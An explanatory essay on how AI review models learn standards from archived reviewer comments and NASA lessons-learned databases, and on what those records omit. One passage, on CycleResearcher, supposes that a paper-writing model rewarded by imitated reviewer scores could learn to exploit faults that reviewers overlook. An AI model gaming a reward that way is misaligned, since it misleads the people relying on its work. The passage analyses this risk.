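# Learning standards from past reviewer comments, and what the record leaves out

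## How models learn standards from past reviews

In a review, someone other than the author examines a piece of work before an organisation accepts it. Software companies review code changes, conferences and journals review papers, and funders and engineering firms review proposals and designs. Most reviews now take place in systems that store the reviewers' comments, so a large company or a research field can hold many years of them. Researchers have trained neural networks to write review comments since at least 2018, according to the survey *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025), and large language models now do most of this work. The hope is that a model will learn what an organisation counts as good work without anyone having to state it. But the stored comments cover only part of what reviewers require, so a model trained on them learns from only that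 part.

### A code change and a research paper

In code review, a developer submits a change and a reviewer checks that its logic is correct, that it follows the project's conventions and that it brings no new risk (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices*). The change is then either sent back for revision or merged into the main body of code. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Japanese company GA technologies. The change concerned a web interface that takes a list of identifiers. A reviewer wrote that "it seems good to specify a maximum and a minimum" for the number of identifiers, and attached a code snippet with the two settings that would do it.

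That remark is a comment, and the standard behind it is what the reviewer or the organisation requires of good work, whether or not anyone has written it down. The standard could be narrow (lists of identifiers need limits) or broad (no single request may set off unlimited work), and a reader can't tell which from the comment. When the company's review system, Kleene, later turned the thread into a general rule, the language model that drafted the rule added a reason: without an upper limit, the work done by queries and loops grows with the list. Asada and colleagues searched the original thread for that reason and found no matching passage. The reviewer may well have had it in mind, but nobody can tell from the record.

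Silence is the absence of a comment on some point. Suppose the same change also renamed a field, and the reviewer didn't comment on the name. The reviewer may have approved of the name, overlooked it, or disliked it but let it pass. The review archive contains the comments, the work they refer to and sometimes the decisions. The outcome record is the decision alone, in this case the team's decision to merge the change.

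A research paper leaves the same kinds of trace in a different form. The machine-learning conference ICLR publishes its reviews on the website OpenReview. According to *ProReviewer* (2026), each review has a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions, an overall rating from 1 to 10 and a score for the reviewer's confidence. If a reviewer complains under "weaknesses" that a paper compares its method with too few rivals, but writes nothing about its statistics, and the conference rejects the paper, then the complaint is a comment, the lack of any remark on the statistics is silence, and the rejection is the outcome record. Outcome records are plentiful but coarse, because each one gives a single verdict on a whole paper. For *ReviewGuard* (2026), Rasool, Huang and colleagues collected 19,317 AI papers from OpenReview, of which 10,253 were rejections and 5,567 were acceptances.

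### Four ways to learn from an archive

Fine-tuning trains a language model further on examples of a specific task. Here, each example pairs a piece of work with a reviewer's comment on it, and training makes the model more likely to write that comment, word by word, when given the work. *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a collection of such pairs that is drawn from public software projects and still widely used. Its training portion has 117,739 pairs, each with one comment and a few changed lines of code with their immediate surroundings. For reviews of papers, the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenReviewer, a model fine-tuned on 79,000 expert reviews. A collection for writing comments contains only work that received a comment, so a model can't learn from it when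 not to comment. For that purpose, Li and colleagues made a separate collection that labels every change with a comment as suspicious and every change without one as correct.

A model can also look up similar past comments at the moment of review, with no further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LAURA*, convert each code change into a list of 256 numbers that represents its content, compare those numbers with the ones for 298,494 past changes, and put the closest matches into the model's instructions together with the comments they received. A simpler tool in Ochodek and Staron (2025), *ACoRA*, works line by line: for a line with the misspelling "Substract", it finds an earlier line with the same misspelling and shows what the reviewer wrote about that one. Retrieval depends heavily on what the archive happens to contain. On the Wireshark project, one version of the tool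 gave fully correct suggestions 99.6% of the time when it answered only for very close matches, which covered about 15% of the lines. When it always offered the nearest match, however distant, the figure fell to 40.7%. (A suggestion here is a category of problem, such as naming or logic, and not the text of a comment.)

Another approach is to turn comments into a rubric, an explicit list of criteria for judging work. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads a collection of comments and proposes criteria that would explain them. It then uses those criteria to predict what reviewers wrote about particular passages, and revises the criteria where the predictions are wrong. The rubric is ordinary text, so people can read and correct it before a model applies it to new work.

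The remaining method trains models on outcome records instead of comments. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) train a model to read a short statement of a study's question and theory and predict which of four journal tiers the study was published in. The tier label reflects many judgements, including those that nobody explained, but it does not identify which feature of the study led to it.

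Developers often combine these routes. Rasool and colleagues, for example, fine-tune a model on reviews and then train it further on how often other researchers later cited each paper.

### From the reviewer's standard to the trained model

Take a fault in some piece of work, and the standard that it violates. Before a model can learn about that standard from comments, a series of things has to happen. The reviewer notices the fault and writes about it. The archive keeps the comment, along with the version of the work it refers to. Whoever builds the training set selects the comment. Finally, the model has to connect the comment with the feature of the work that prompted it. Up to the point of training, the chances multiply:

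share of faults that reach the training set = P(noticed) × P(written, if noticed) × P(kept, if written) × P(selected, if kept)

The comment probability is the chance that a reviewer writes a comment about a fault present in the reviewed work. It equals P(noticed) × P(written, if noticed). In an invented example, reviewers notice 90% of badly chosen names and write about two thirds of those, which gives a comment probability of 0.6. They notice only 20% of race conditions (errors that appear when two processes run at the same time) but always write about the ones they notice, which gives 0.2. If the two faults are equally common in the code, the archive will hold three comments about names for every comment about race conditions. Unequal losses like these change how important each kind of fault appears, whereas equal losses would only make the archive smaller.

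Comments that were never written are the hardest to recover, because they leave no record. Some are missing because reviewers get tired. Heumüller and Ortmeier cite research by Fregnan and colleagues in which the number of comments on a file correlated with its place in the alphabetical list that reviewers work through, probably because attention fades. The same fault could then get a comment in one file but not in another, for reasons unrelated to the standard. Reviewers may also leave a fault out deliberately, because they judge it too small to mention or raise it in conversation instead.

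After writing, the comment has at least existed, and someone may be able to find it again. The archive can still separate it from its object. ICLR lets authors revise their papers while review is under way, so the builders of *ProReviewer* had to match each set of reviews with the paper as first submitted; otherwise a review might complain about a missing experiment in a paper that now contains it. Selection then removes a great deal:

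- Li and colleagues leave out projects with fewer than 1,500 pull requests (bundles of changes submitted for review). They drop comments by the author of the change, and where several comments concern the same few lines they keep only the earliest.
- At GA technologies, Asada and colleagues started from 3,579 comment threads, all of them from merged changes in 19 code repositories whose developers had chosen to take part. Two rounds of screening passed 961 threads, and the pipeline eventually put 544 rules into use. Changes that the team never merged contributed nothing, whatever reviewers had written about them.
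- The DeepReviewer model learned from about 13,000 papers, all from ICLR. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) questions whether training sets so concentrated in place and time can generalise to other venues and fields.

The builders have good reasons for most of these choices. An author's reply in a thread is usually not a review, and a model needs clean examples. But each choice removes some standards more than others, and the builders seldom know which ones.

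Information can go missing even in training. Rasool and colleagues worked with a limit of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for the opening pages of a conference paper. If a reviewer objected to an experiment near the end, the model would not see the experiment and might not see the objection either.

A model learns from the comments reviewers wrote when they found a fault, so some of their work never reaches it. A reviewer may run the code, follow up a citation or recompute a total, find everything in order and move on. This is an unrecorded check, one that leaves no trace in the archive because the work passed. If authors nearly always meet a requirement, reviewers almost never have reason to comment on it, so the comments a model learns from will hardly mention it, however much the organisation cares about it.

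### Why this is an alignment question

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, and training them requires some signal of what that is. Automatic tests, such as proof checkers and software tests, provide this signal easily where they exist. Gong and colleagues point out that no such test can identify which untested idea deserves scientists' attention, and they propose using the record of past publication decisions as an "alignment signal" instead. Similar questions include whether code will be easy to maintain and whether a design is prudent. Past human judgement is a main source of training signal for such questions, so developers don't teach the model to value what the record omits.

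Wu and colleagues describe CycleResearcher, in which one model learns to imitate the scores that human reviewers gave to papers, and those imitated scores serve as the reward for a second model that writes papers. If human reviewers rarely noticed a certain fault and never marked papers down for it, the imitated scores will not fall when the fault appears, so the writing model is not penalized for it. If the fault also makes papers look more impressive, training may even encourage it.

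Testing can also miss what past reviews leave out. Developers commonly grade a reviewing model by comparing its comments with those that people wrote on the same work. Tufano and Bavota (2025) note in *Automating Code Review* that when a model correctly identifies a problem the human reviewers missed, no human comment matches it, so the test counts it as an error. A model that had somehow learned the full standard could therefore score worse than one that had learned only the recorded part.

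A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about good code and good science, so it can supply some of the missing standards itself. GA technologies has some data on how many. Before its system drafts a rule from a comment, it hides the comment and has a model review the same change up to three times. In 974 such tests, the model failed to produce an equivalent comment 627 times, or 64%. This was not a controlled experiment. Most of the threads had already passed a screening for value, several versions of the model took part, and another model judged which comments were equivalent. A model may also fail to raise a principle it has learned. Still, the figure suggests that general training supplies only some of what an organisation's reviewers ask for. If the rest is missing from the archive too, the model may have no way to learn it unless someone asks the reviewers.

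### Noise, bias and omission

Researchers who complain about review data usually complain about noise, meaning comments that are wrong or useless as examples. Such comments are common. In *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*, Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026) drew 383 pairs of code and comment at random from the collection that Li and colleagues built. Two reviewers judged whether a model could reasonably learn to write each comment from the code beside it, and they rejected 184, or 48%. Of these, 98 asked for no change, 25 were unclear, and 61 depended on something outside the lines shown. Centellas-Claros and colleagues are rightly reluctant to call all of these comments noise. Many were sensible things for one colleague to write to another, and the 61 were unlearnable only because Li and colleagues had cut away the context.

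Developers can reduce noise by deleting or rewriting comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compares models trained on 20,000 original comments with models trained on rewritten versions, and reports that the models trained on rewritten comments matched their targets more closely word for word. Each model had its own version of the comments as its target, so part of the gain may only mean that tidier comments are easier to predict. Rewriting can't help with faults that no one commented on, and deleting comments can leave even more out of the record. Of the 184 rejected comments, 56 were questions that proposed no change. A question such as "Why is there no limit on this list?" may be the only trace of a standard in the whole archive.

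Bias is a different problem because the comments accurately reflect a bad standard. Tufano and Bavota report that models trained to predict which code changes reviewers will approve were biased against changes from newcomers. Rasool and colleagues similarly argue that models that imitate peer reviewers inherit their tendency to undervalue work that later proves influential. More complete records would not help, since a model that learned them perfectly would only reproduce the bad standard more faithfully.

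An omission occurs when the standard is good and the surviving comments are right, but part of the standard was never written down or was not kept. Omissions are harder to detect than noise or bias. Anyone can find noise by reading the comments, and can look for bias by comparing reviewers' judgements with some other measure of quality. To find an omission, someone has to examine the work itself or ask the reviewers what else they required. Suppose two companies' archives contain no comments on whether their software is usable by blind people. At one company, reviewers test every change for this and the developers always get it right. At the other, nobody has ever thought about it. A model can learn only the same thing about this requirement from either company's comments.

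## What lessons-learned repositories show

A lessons-learned repository is a database in which staff record what they learned from a project, so that later projects can repeat what worked and avoid what failed. NASA, the US space agency, put its Lessons Learned Information System online in the mid-1990s. Auditors published detailed reports on it in 2002 and 2012, and both times asked managers why they did or didn't use it. A review archive differs from such a database in important ways, but the two audits show in unusual detail how a record of good practice comes to have gaps.

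### The 2002 audit

In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it tried to land. The lander was not designed to send data during the descent, although NASA had already learned how important such data are from the loss of an earlier probe, Mars Observer. Investigators could conclude only that false signals from the landing legs had most probably shut the engines down too early. After this and other failures, members of Congress wanted to know whether NASA was learning from its mistakes. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, responded with its report *NASA* (2002).

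NASA's rules told managers to consult its lessons-learned database before major milestones and to submit any significant lesson. In the summer of 2001 GAO sent a questionnaire to all 192 programme and project managers, and 115 completed it. In the previous two years, 23% had submitted a lesson and 43% had not. The survey also found that 27% had not known the database existed, and that 53% found the lessons they had seen useful less than a quarter of the time. The managers who did not reply may have cared even less about the subject, though GAO thought the replies were representative.

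Managers told GAO that they had little time to write lessons and feared that a lesson about a failure would make them look like bad managers. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up," one of them wrote. This fear probably affects which lessons people submit as well as how many, because the safest lessons to submit are those that don't reflect badly on anyone in particular.

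The database also held few accounts of what successful projects had done right. One example came from the Deep Space 1 probe project, which kept the same management team from the start to the end of its primary mission. Managers asked for more accounts like this, and one manager argued that a project could avoid every known mistake and still not find the best way to work.

NASA kept accepted lessons in its database indefinitely and never rechecked whether they were still current or relevant. By 2002, the database held more than 900 lessons. NASA counted visits and searches but not how often projects applied a lesson, so it could not tell which lessons had stopped being useful.

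### Who filled the database

Ten years later NASA's own auditors returned to the subject in the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). They counted the lessons that each part of the agency had contributed:

| NASA facility | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 80 | 85 |
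| Jet Propulsion Laboratory | 14 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 10 | 71 |
| Ames | 34 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Dryden | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Marshall | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 15 |
| Langley | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Goddard | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Glenn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Johnson | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Headquarters | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Stennis | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
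| All | 87 | 20 | 21 | 20 | 23 | 94 | 265 |

Kennedy, NASA's launch site in Florida, entered 80 lessons in 2010, and 78 of them were about the Space Shuttle. The Shuttle last flew in July 2011, so staff may have been writing down what they knew before the programme closed, but the auditors don't give a reason.

A learner that estimated where NASA's problems arise by counting the 94 lessons from 2010 would place 85% of the problems at Kennedy and 83% in the Shuttle programme. It would place 11% at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, which builds planetary probes, and none at Goddard, Johnson or five other facilities. Using the 2009 lessons, it would have placed 9% at Kennedy and 65% at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Nobody would think that Kennedy's risks had grown forty times in a year. The counts mix up how often something went wrong with how likely people were to write about it.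 Counts in a review archive have the same flaw when some problems are more likely than others to draw comments. The 2010 lessons were also mostly about the Shuttle, which was about to stop flying.

Adding more years of data reduces the imbalance only a little, because three batches (Kennedy's from 2010 and those from Ames and Dryden in 2005) make up 134 of the 265 lessons, just over half. The learner could also give more weight to centres that submit less, for instance in proportion to the number of missions they run. Marshall's three lessons from 2010 would then count for more, but no weight would change Goddard's zero. A language model's general training also covers a good deal about spaceflight, so it wouldn't treat Goddard's satellites as free of risk. What it learned from the database would still bias it towards the Shuttle.

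The Jet Propulsion Laboratory was the steady contributor, with 10 to 15 lessons every year. In the fiscal years 2008 to 2010 it entered 35 lessons and Glenn entered five. Funding doesn't explain the difference, because headquarters gave the laboratory $70,000 for lessons in those years and gave Glenn about $470,000, some of it for agency-wide work. These were also the only two centres that fully followed NASA's lessons procedure, so following it was evidently not enough. The laboratory had its own lessons process covering all its projects, which may explain the difference.

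### Why lessons did not arrive

The auditors also surveyed the managers of 28 space projects that NASA had launched since 2005. Only 12 had contributed a lesson, and only 10 knew of the current rule that they should. Each reason for not contributing kept a particular kind of knowledge out of the database. The manager of a series of satellites said the team applied its lessons directly to the next satellite and thought them useless to anyone else, so the lessons this team used most were missing. Another manager's project had built one-of-a-kind technology and described the work in technical reports, which NASA keeps in a different system. A third had presented the project's lessons at seminars and considered the database "just not an effective tool".

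Another manager pointed to the budget. Writing up lessons was unfunded work on projects that were nearly always short of time and money, and soon after launch NASA disbanded the team and moved its members to other projects. NASA's rules may have made this worse. The 2002 and 2005 versions called for lessons throughout a project, but a 2007 revision called for them only at its close, when the manager who had made the early decisions might have left long before. The NASA Office of Inspector General partly blames inconsistent policy for the drop in lessons. The 2007 revision can't explain most of that drop, because contributions had already fallen from 87 to 20 the year before, but it could have affected which lessons people remembered.

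Under the official procedure, a committee at the centre checked each submitted lesson, with a specialist if necessary, and turned it into a formal text with a recommendation. The centre's data manager then arranged clearance for export control (US law restricts the sharing of some space technology), patents, legal matters and public affairs. Finally, a manager at headquarters reviewed the lesson and a curator put it online for the public to read.

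Each of these steps has good reasons behind it, but they give several people grounds to remove a technical figure, a contractor's name or an embarrassing detail, and few of those people have any reason to restore it. Neither audit compares lessons before and after clearance, so it is unknown how much is lost. The procedure also varied between centres, and half of the ten did not use a committee to develop lessons.

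### Lessons that do not state when they apply

Lessons-learned systems outside NASA also had disappointing results. In *Intelligent lessons learned systems*, Weber et al. (2001) surveyed the systems that companies, governments and armed forces had been running since the late 1980s, and concluded that they did little to spread knowledge. Weber et al. attributed this to the lessons being free text and the systems being separate from the work they should have informed.

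Free text is a problem because a lesson applies only in particular circumstances. *An Intelligent Lessons Learned Process* (Weber, Aha and colleagues, 2002) defines a lesson as a summary of an experience that should change how an organisation does something, "under the conditions for which that lesson applies". An empty text box doesn't make the writer state those conditions, so *Bridging the Lesson Distribution Gap* (Aha, Weber and colleagues) proposes a format with separate fields for the task, the conditions, the suggestion and how someone learned the lesson. One of its examples, adapted from the US Navy's repository, concerns medical supplies for an evacuation. The suggestion is to increase the inventory by a third, and one of the conditions is a tropical climate. Without that condition, planners could take the extra supplies to places where the lesson doesn't apply.

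The second fault is that the database is separate from the work. Aha and colleagues list the assumptions behind a separate search tool: that people believe the database is worth consulting, have the time and skill to find the right lesson, interpret it correctly, and remember the database when they need it. After interviewing intended users, they concluded that these assumptions were unrealistic.

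Aha and colleagues built a system that monitored a planner's work and displayed a lesson when its task and conditions matched the plan. In a computer simulation of 100 evacuations, lessons cut the average duration from 39 hours 50 minutes to 32 hours 48 minutes, and casualties among the evacuees from 11.5% to 8.7%. This is weak evidence because the planner was simulated too, and they had used the available lessons to build the program that scored the plans, so plans that followed those lessons were almost bound to do well. They also chose the 11 lessons in the test partly for their clarity, whereas a real system has to work with whatever people have written.

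### A space research centre in 2025

These problems persist in more recent practice. In *Learning From Software Failures*, Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten engineers who develop flight software at a national space research centre. They expected to find better practice in the department, which supports about 15 space missions and where mistakes can be very expensive. But all ten engineers said there was no formal process for learning from failures, and half said the department didn't document lessons. All ten had seen the same kinds of failure recur.

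Most of what the engineers learned was tacit knowledge, which a person uses but has not put into words, or cannot. They all took their problems to the same senior colleague, who described a call from a project manager in tears because nobody could start the satellite. The colleague recognised the failure immediately because the team had fixed it three months earlier. Several engineers worried about what would happen when people left, and one had joined just before an experienced colleague left with much of the relevant knowledge.

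Some lessons were recorded, but they were scattered across a wiki, meeting notes, scientific papers and merge requests (another name for pull requests). The engineers also disagreed about what counts as a lesson. One said the lesson from an issue would be to fix the issue. A record like that describes the repair but leaves out the general rule that would prevent the next failure.

According to one engineer, the hardware groups at other institutes kept a knowledge base of typical faults, and colleagues thought hardware teams were more careful because their mistakes cost more to correct. If so, a model trained on the written lessons would learn more about hardware than about software, even if software failed just as often.

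The study is small and relies on what people said about their own work. The lead author was an intern at the centre, and two of the ten interviewees were co-authors, although they took no part in the analysis. But Anandayuvaraj and colleagues also interviewed engineers at four organisations in other industries, including defence and healthcare, and their answers were much the same.

### What better search can fix

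The complaints in these studies fall into two groups: failures of use, where the database contains a good lesson but the person who needs it doesn't find it or never looks, and failures of content, where the lesson is missing or recorded in a misleading form. The Mars Polar Lander seems to be a failure of use, since NASA had already learned the lesson about descent data.

Language models should help a great deal with failures to use recorded lessons. In 2001, 58% of managers told GAO that they couldn't retrieve the right lesson at the right time, and one official estimated that reviewing the whole database would take about two weeks. 900 lessons are a small amount of text for a current model. The usual technique is retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model passages related to a question, much as the review tool LAURA gives it past comments. Petniunas, Iturra-Bocaz and Galuscakova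 (2026), in *RAG in the Aerospace Domain*, built a website of this kind on more than 10,000 NASA technical documents and mission lessons reports. They compared open LLaMA models with closed OpenAI models, using automatic measures and user studies, and found the approach effective for both technical and non-technical people. A similar model inside an engineer's design software could also raise a lesson without being asked, as Aha and colleagues wanted.

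However, such tests take the collection as given. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) compares nine search methods on documents about space debris and on questions about European space missions. For each question, the test data include passages that don't answer it, so a method can lose marks for picking them. This is a sensible way to compare search methods, but it can't detect when a lesson that a user needs was never written down, because there is then no correct passage to find.

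NASA's experience is also a reason for caution. After the 2002 audit, it improved its database's search function. By the 2012 audit, 16 of the 28 project managers had used the database, but only six of them described it as useful. Some still had trouble finding things, while others complained that the contents were outdated or came from projects too different from their own. One had found nothing useful but was pleased to have "checked this box". Language models now offer much better search than the keyword search of 2012, so better search might still help, but these complaints suggest that search was only part of the problem.

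### What any learner inherits

Even a model that reads every lesson perfectly can learn only from the lessons that people submitted and NASA cleared. It can't learn a lesson that the satellite team applied to its next satellite without telling anyone. If a lawyer removed the detail that made a lesson specific, the model learns the vaguer version.

A language model can sometimes fix missing conditions. If they appear elsewhere in the text, the model can find them and move them to the right place, which would have taken an analyst in 2001. But it can only guess at conditions the writer left out, as GA technologies' model did when it added a reason to its rule about list limits.

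Outdated lessons are probably the easiest of these faults to repair, because the text exists and someone can compare it with current practice. But the model also needs information about what has changed. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, recommends language models for searching NASA's design reviews, test results and procurement records, but warns that historical data don't always reflect changes in policy or new legal precedents. A model with only the old records could recommend a type of contract that the rules no longer favour.

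Better access may even make the gaps harder to notice. A manager who browses the database can see that Glenn contributed six lessons in six years. But if the manager asks a question and gets one coherent answer, that answer may not show how few lessons it is based on, or that most centres contributed almost none.

### How far the comparison with reviews goes

The finding that few people contribute lessons doesn't apply directly to review comments. NASA managers wrote lessons after the work, to help other projects. The rules required these lessons, but a project could go ahead without them, so in practice managers were volunteering. Reviewers write comments as part of the review, and in many software teams a change can't go ahead until the reviewer has responded. This produces far more material. All of NASA entered 265 lessons in six years, while GA technologies alone had thousands of comment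 threads to draw on.

Some other faults of the NASA database should also be milder in a review archive. Reviewers comment while the work is in front of them, so they don't have to remember at the end of a project what went wrong at the start. They point out other people's mistakes, which takes less courage than admitting their own, though they may have different reasons to hold back. Comments inside a company don't normally go through its lawyers and press office. There is also some direct evidence in favour of reviews. The managers GAO surveyed named engineering reviews, project briefings and conversations with colleagues as their main sources of lessons, ahead of the official database.

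But a reviewer who has to review the work doesn't have to write down every fault. Three good comments are enough to do the job, even if a fourth fault goes unmentioned, so a large part of what reviewers record is still voluntary. The uneven contributions at NASA are therefore a fair warning. A team whose reviewers comment a lot can fill an archive as Kennedy filled the database in 2010, and a model may then treat that team's concerns as those of the whole organisation.

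Positive comments are probably scarce in reviews too, though more so in code review than in reviews of papers, which often have a section for strengths. Reviewers probably omit the conditions for their advice more often than lesson writers do, because they are writing to one colleague who already knows the project rather than trying to inform strangers. Old comments also stay in an archive after the rule behind them has changed, unless someone removes them.

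Neither kind of record includes what people settle in conversation. If an engineer at the space research centre asks the senior colleague for advice before submitting a change, the fault never reaches the review, so nobody comments on it. The satellite manager's explanation has a parallel in software. When a team gets tired of making the same comment, it may write an automatic check that rejects the fault before a reviewer sees it. The team then enforces the requirement on every change, and reviewers stop commenting on it.

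## Turning past comments into written rules

NASA asked its managers to write up lessons as an extra task, and many of them never did. Reviewers' comments already exist, so the only work left is to generalise from them, which a language model can do. Companies now sell this as a feature. Cursor, which makes a code editor and an AI reviewer called Bugbot, reported in April 2026 that users had let Bugbot learn from reviews in more than 110,000 code repositories, and that it had written more than 44,000 rules. But such rules may lack whatever the comments lack, and writing and selecting them can lose more information.

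### How Feedback-to-Rubrics works

The Japanese company Sakana AI published Feedback-to-Rubrics in May 2026. Yoshida and colleagues start from documents in which a reviewer has attached comments to particular passages, and proceed in four steps:

1. A language model reads the training documents with their comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion has a condition for when it applies, the concern to raise, a boundary that separates it from similar criteria, and real examples of a passage with its comment.
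2. The model then receives a document, a marked passage and the rubric, but not the reviewer's comment. It predicts the comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. Another model acts as judge. It compares the prediction with the real comment, gives a score from 0 to 10 and explains it. A high score requires the same concern at the same level of detail.
4. The first model revises the rubric. For every passage it sees both comments, the score, the judge's explanation and the criteria behind the prediction, so it can trace a bad prediction to a particular criterion. It can then add, split, narrow, merge or delete criteria.

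Steps 2 to 4 run for ten rounds, and Yoshida and colleagues keep the version that scores best on a separate set of documents.

One task uses students' research proposals. A student planned to recruit 50 healthcare and 50 education professionals, and the reviewer asked "Why 50?" and called the number unrealistic for a bachelor's thesis. In the first rubric, this became a criterion about missing details, such as the reason for a sample size. The refined version added feasibility, the reviewer's actual concern. Over the ten rounds, the rubric grew from five criteria to nine, including one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for praise.

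### Results on nine tasks

Yoshida and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks and compared it with a model that had no rubric and another that was given three similar past comments instead of a rubric.

| What the model had | Average score, nine tasks | Score on research proposals |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Three similar past comments | 3.97 | 3.05 |
| First rubric | 4.66 | 3.21 |
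| Refined rubric | 4.93 | 3.42 |

Most of the gain came from the first draft, and the ten rounds of revision added only 0.27 points on average. The average also combines real and synthetic data. Only the research proposals and a set of learners' essays have naturally occurring comments. For the other seven tasks, a language model wrote both the texts and the comments from existing criteria. The average gain was 0.58 points on the two real tasks and 2.74 on six of the synthetic ones, which cover expert fields such as biology and chemistry. In cybersecurity, one of those six, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. Criteria that a model applied systematically are probably much easier to recover than those of a human reviewer.

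The essays had little room to improve because they started at 7.98, but the proposals had plenty of room and gained only 0.42. Without a rubric, the proposals' score had a standard deviation of 0.57 between runs, which is larger than that gain. The proposals come from *Exposía* (2026), a collection of 55 student proposals with 2,253 comments, but Yoshida and colleagues used only 12 of them, all with comments from a single reviewer, and learned from seven. This is weak evidence that the method works on real proposals, though the test is also too small to show that it fails.

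Some comments may also be impossible to capture in any general rubric. One student listed heavy computing needs as a limitation of a medical model. The reviewer replied that these needs arise only in training, and asked whether that wasn't an advantage. The predicted comment instead welcomed the student's acknowledgement of the limitation, and the judge gave it 3 out of 10. Predicting the real comment would have required reasoning about the subject as the reviewer did.

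The six expert fields also have reference rubrics, so Yoshida and colleagues could compare the learned criteria with them. A judge scored how many of the reference criteria each learned rubric covered (recall) and how well it avoided adding others (precision). Refinement raised average recall from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10 and lowered precision slightly, from 7.99 to 7.80. Recall rose most in health, from 3.00 to 6.80, while precision in cybersecurity fell from 8.56 to 7.50. The rubrics also helped a model revise poor drafts. After three rounds, a draft met 4.30 more reference criteria with the refined rubric, compared with 3.41 more without any rubric.

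These are good results, but the comments in these fields came from the same reference rubrics that served as the answer key. The test shows that a model can recover criteria from comments that express them. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that these data are artificial, and say that very few datasets have both real comments and a reference rubric. They also acknowledge that they haven't checked the judge's scores against human judgement in this setting.

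### What the loop cannot learn

Yoshida and colleagues mark the passages in advance and require the model to write exactly one comment on each, so their method doesn't test whether the model can predict where a reviewer would comment. Suppose a proposal makes twenty claims without a citation and the reviewer wrote "Citation needed!" beside three of them. The model that drafts the rubric is given the whole proposal, but the score depends only on those three claims, so a criterion that fits all twenty scores as well as one that fits only the three. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave finding the passages to future work. They fixed the passages because one-to-one comparisons are easier to judge reliably and give more information for revising the rubric.

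Their instructions also forbid the model from introducing new concerns and require at least one real comment as an example for every criterion. They describe the rubric as a summary of reviewers' behaviour, "not a normative checklist". These restrictions make sense for predicting comments and keep the model from inventing requirements, but they also exclude any requirement that nobody commented on. Using the rubric to revise new work, as Yoshida and colleagues did in their own test, still means treating it as a checklist.

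This loss is built into the medical task. Yoshida and colleagues took criteria from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and had a model write answers that met half of the chosen criteria and violated the other half. They then created comments only for the violated criteria, so the criteria an answer met were missing from its comments, much like a reviewer's unrecorded checks. Since they knew which criteria these were, they could have measured how many the learned rubric missed. But they compared rubrics only in the six expert fields, because HealthBench has separate criteria for each conversation and no shared list.

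### What a rule adds to its comments

Kleene, the review system at GA technologies, has a similar gap. Before the company adopts a rule, a model with that rule must catch the original fault and a second, invented one. The system makes the rule more specific if the model misses the original fault and more general if it misses the invented one, and it keeps the most general wording that passes both checks. Asada and colleagues point out that neither check includes code that the model should not flag, so nothing in the procedure penalises a rule for being too broad.

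Asada and colleagues later built 20 code changes around five of the rules. Ten contained a fault that a review should report. They altered one detail in the other ten so that either the rule's trigger was missing or an exception in the rule applied. They then gave a model the changes alone, with the original comment thread, or with the finished rule.

| What the model had | Faults reported, of 10 | Wrong requests, trigger missing, of 5 | Wrong requests, exception applies, of 5 |
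|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Original comment thread | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Finished rule | 10 | 2 | 2 |

The model found faults nearly as well with the raw thread as with the rule. One thread was a single sentence asking a colleague to write out "opportunity" in full, and from this the model correctly objected to a variable called "bk". But where an exception applied, the model wrongly asked for a change in four cases out of five with the thread, compared with one out of five with neither thread nor rule. A reviewer's comment shows what the reviewer objected to, but usually not when the same reviewer would have let the matter pass. The model did better with the finished rules, which included the exceptions. There were very few cases, however, and Asada and colleagues built them knowing the rules, which may favour the rules.

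The model adds material as it writes, so a rule can contain an exception that isn't in the thread. Asada and colleagues searched the original threads for the sources of 56 clauses, from 12 rules, that had been cited as the reason for later review comments. Only two were explicit in the threads. Another 38 added conditions or steps to something a reviewer had written, and the researchers could find no source for the other 16. The additions may well be sensible, but the study doesn't measure whether they improved the rules. A team that adopts such rules is also adopting some standards for good code that came from the model.

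### Criteria too rare to keep

A system that finds criteria in thousands of reviews needs a way to choose among them, and the obvious one is frequency. *RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses about 12,000 ICLR papers and their reviews. GPT-5.2 splits each review into single remarks and infers the question behind each one. For example, if a reviewer wrote that all the components had appeared in earlier work, the question is whether the method is new enough. The system then groups similar questions, writes one standard version for each group, and merges duplicates until the list stops changing. The 40 questions that cover more than a set share of the papers become general criteria, which the system applies to every new paper. Guo and colleagues don't state the share.

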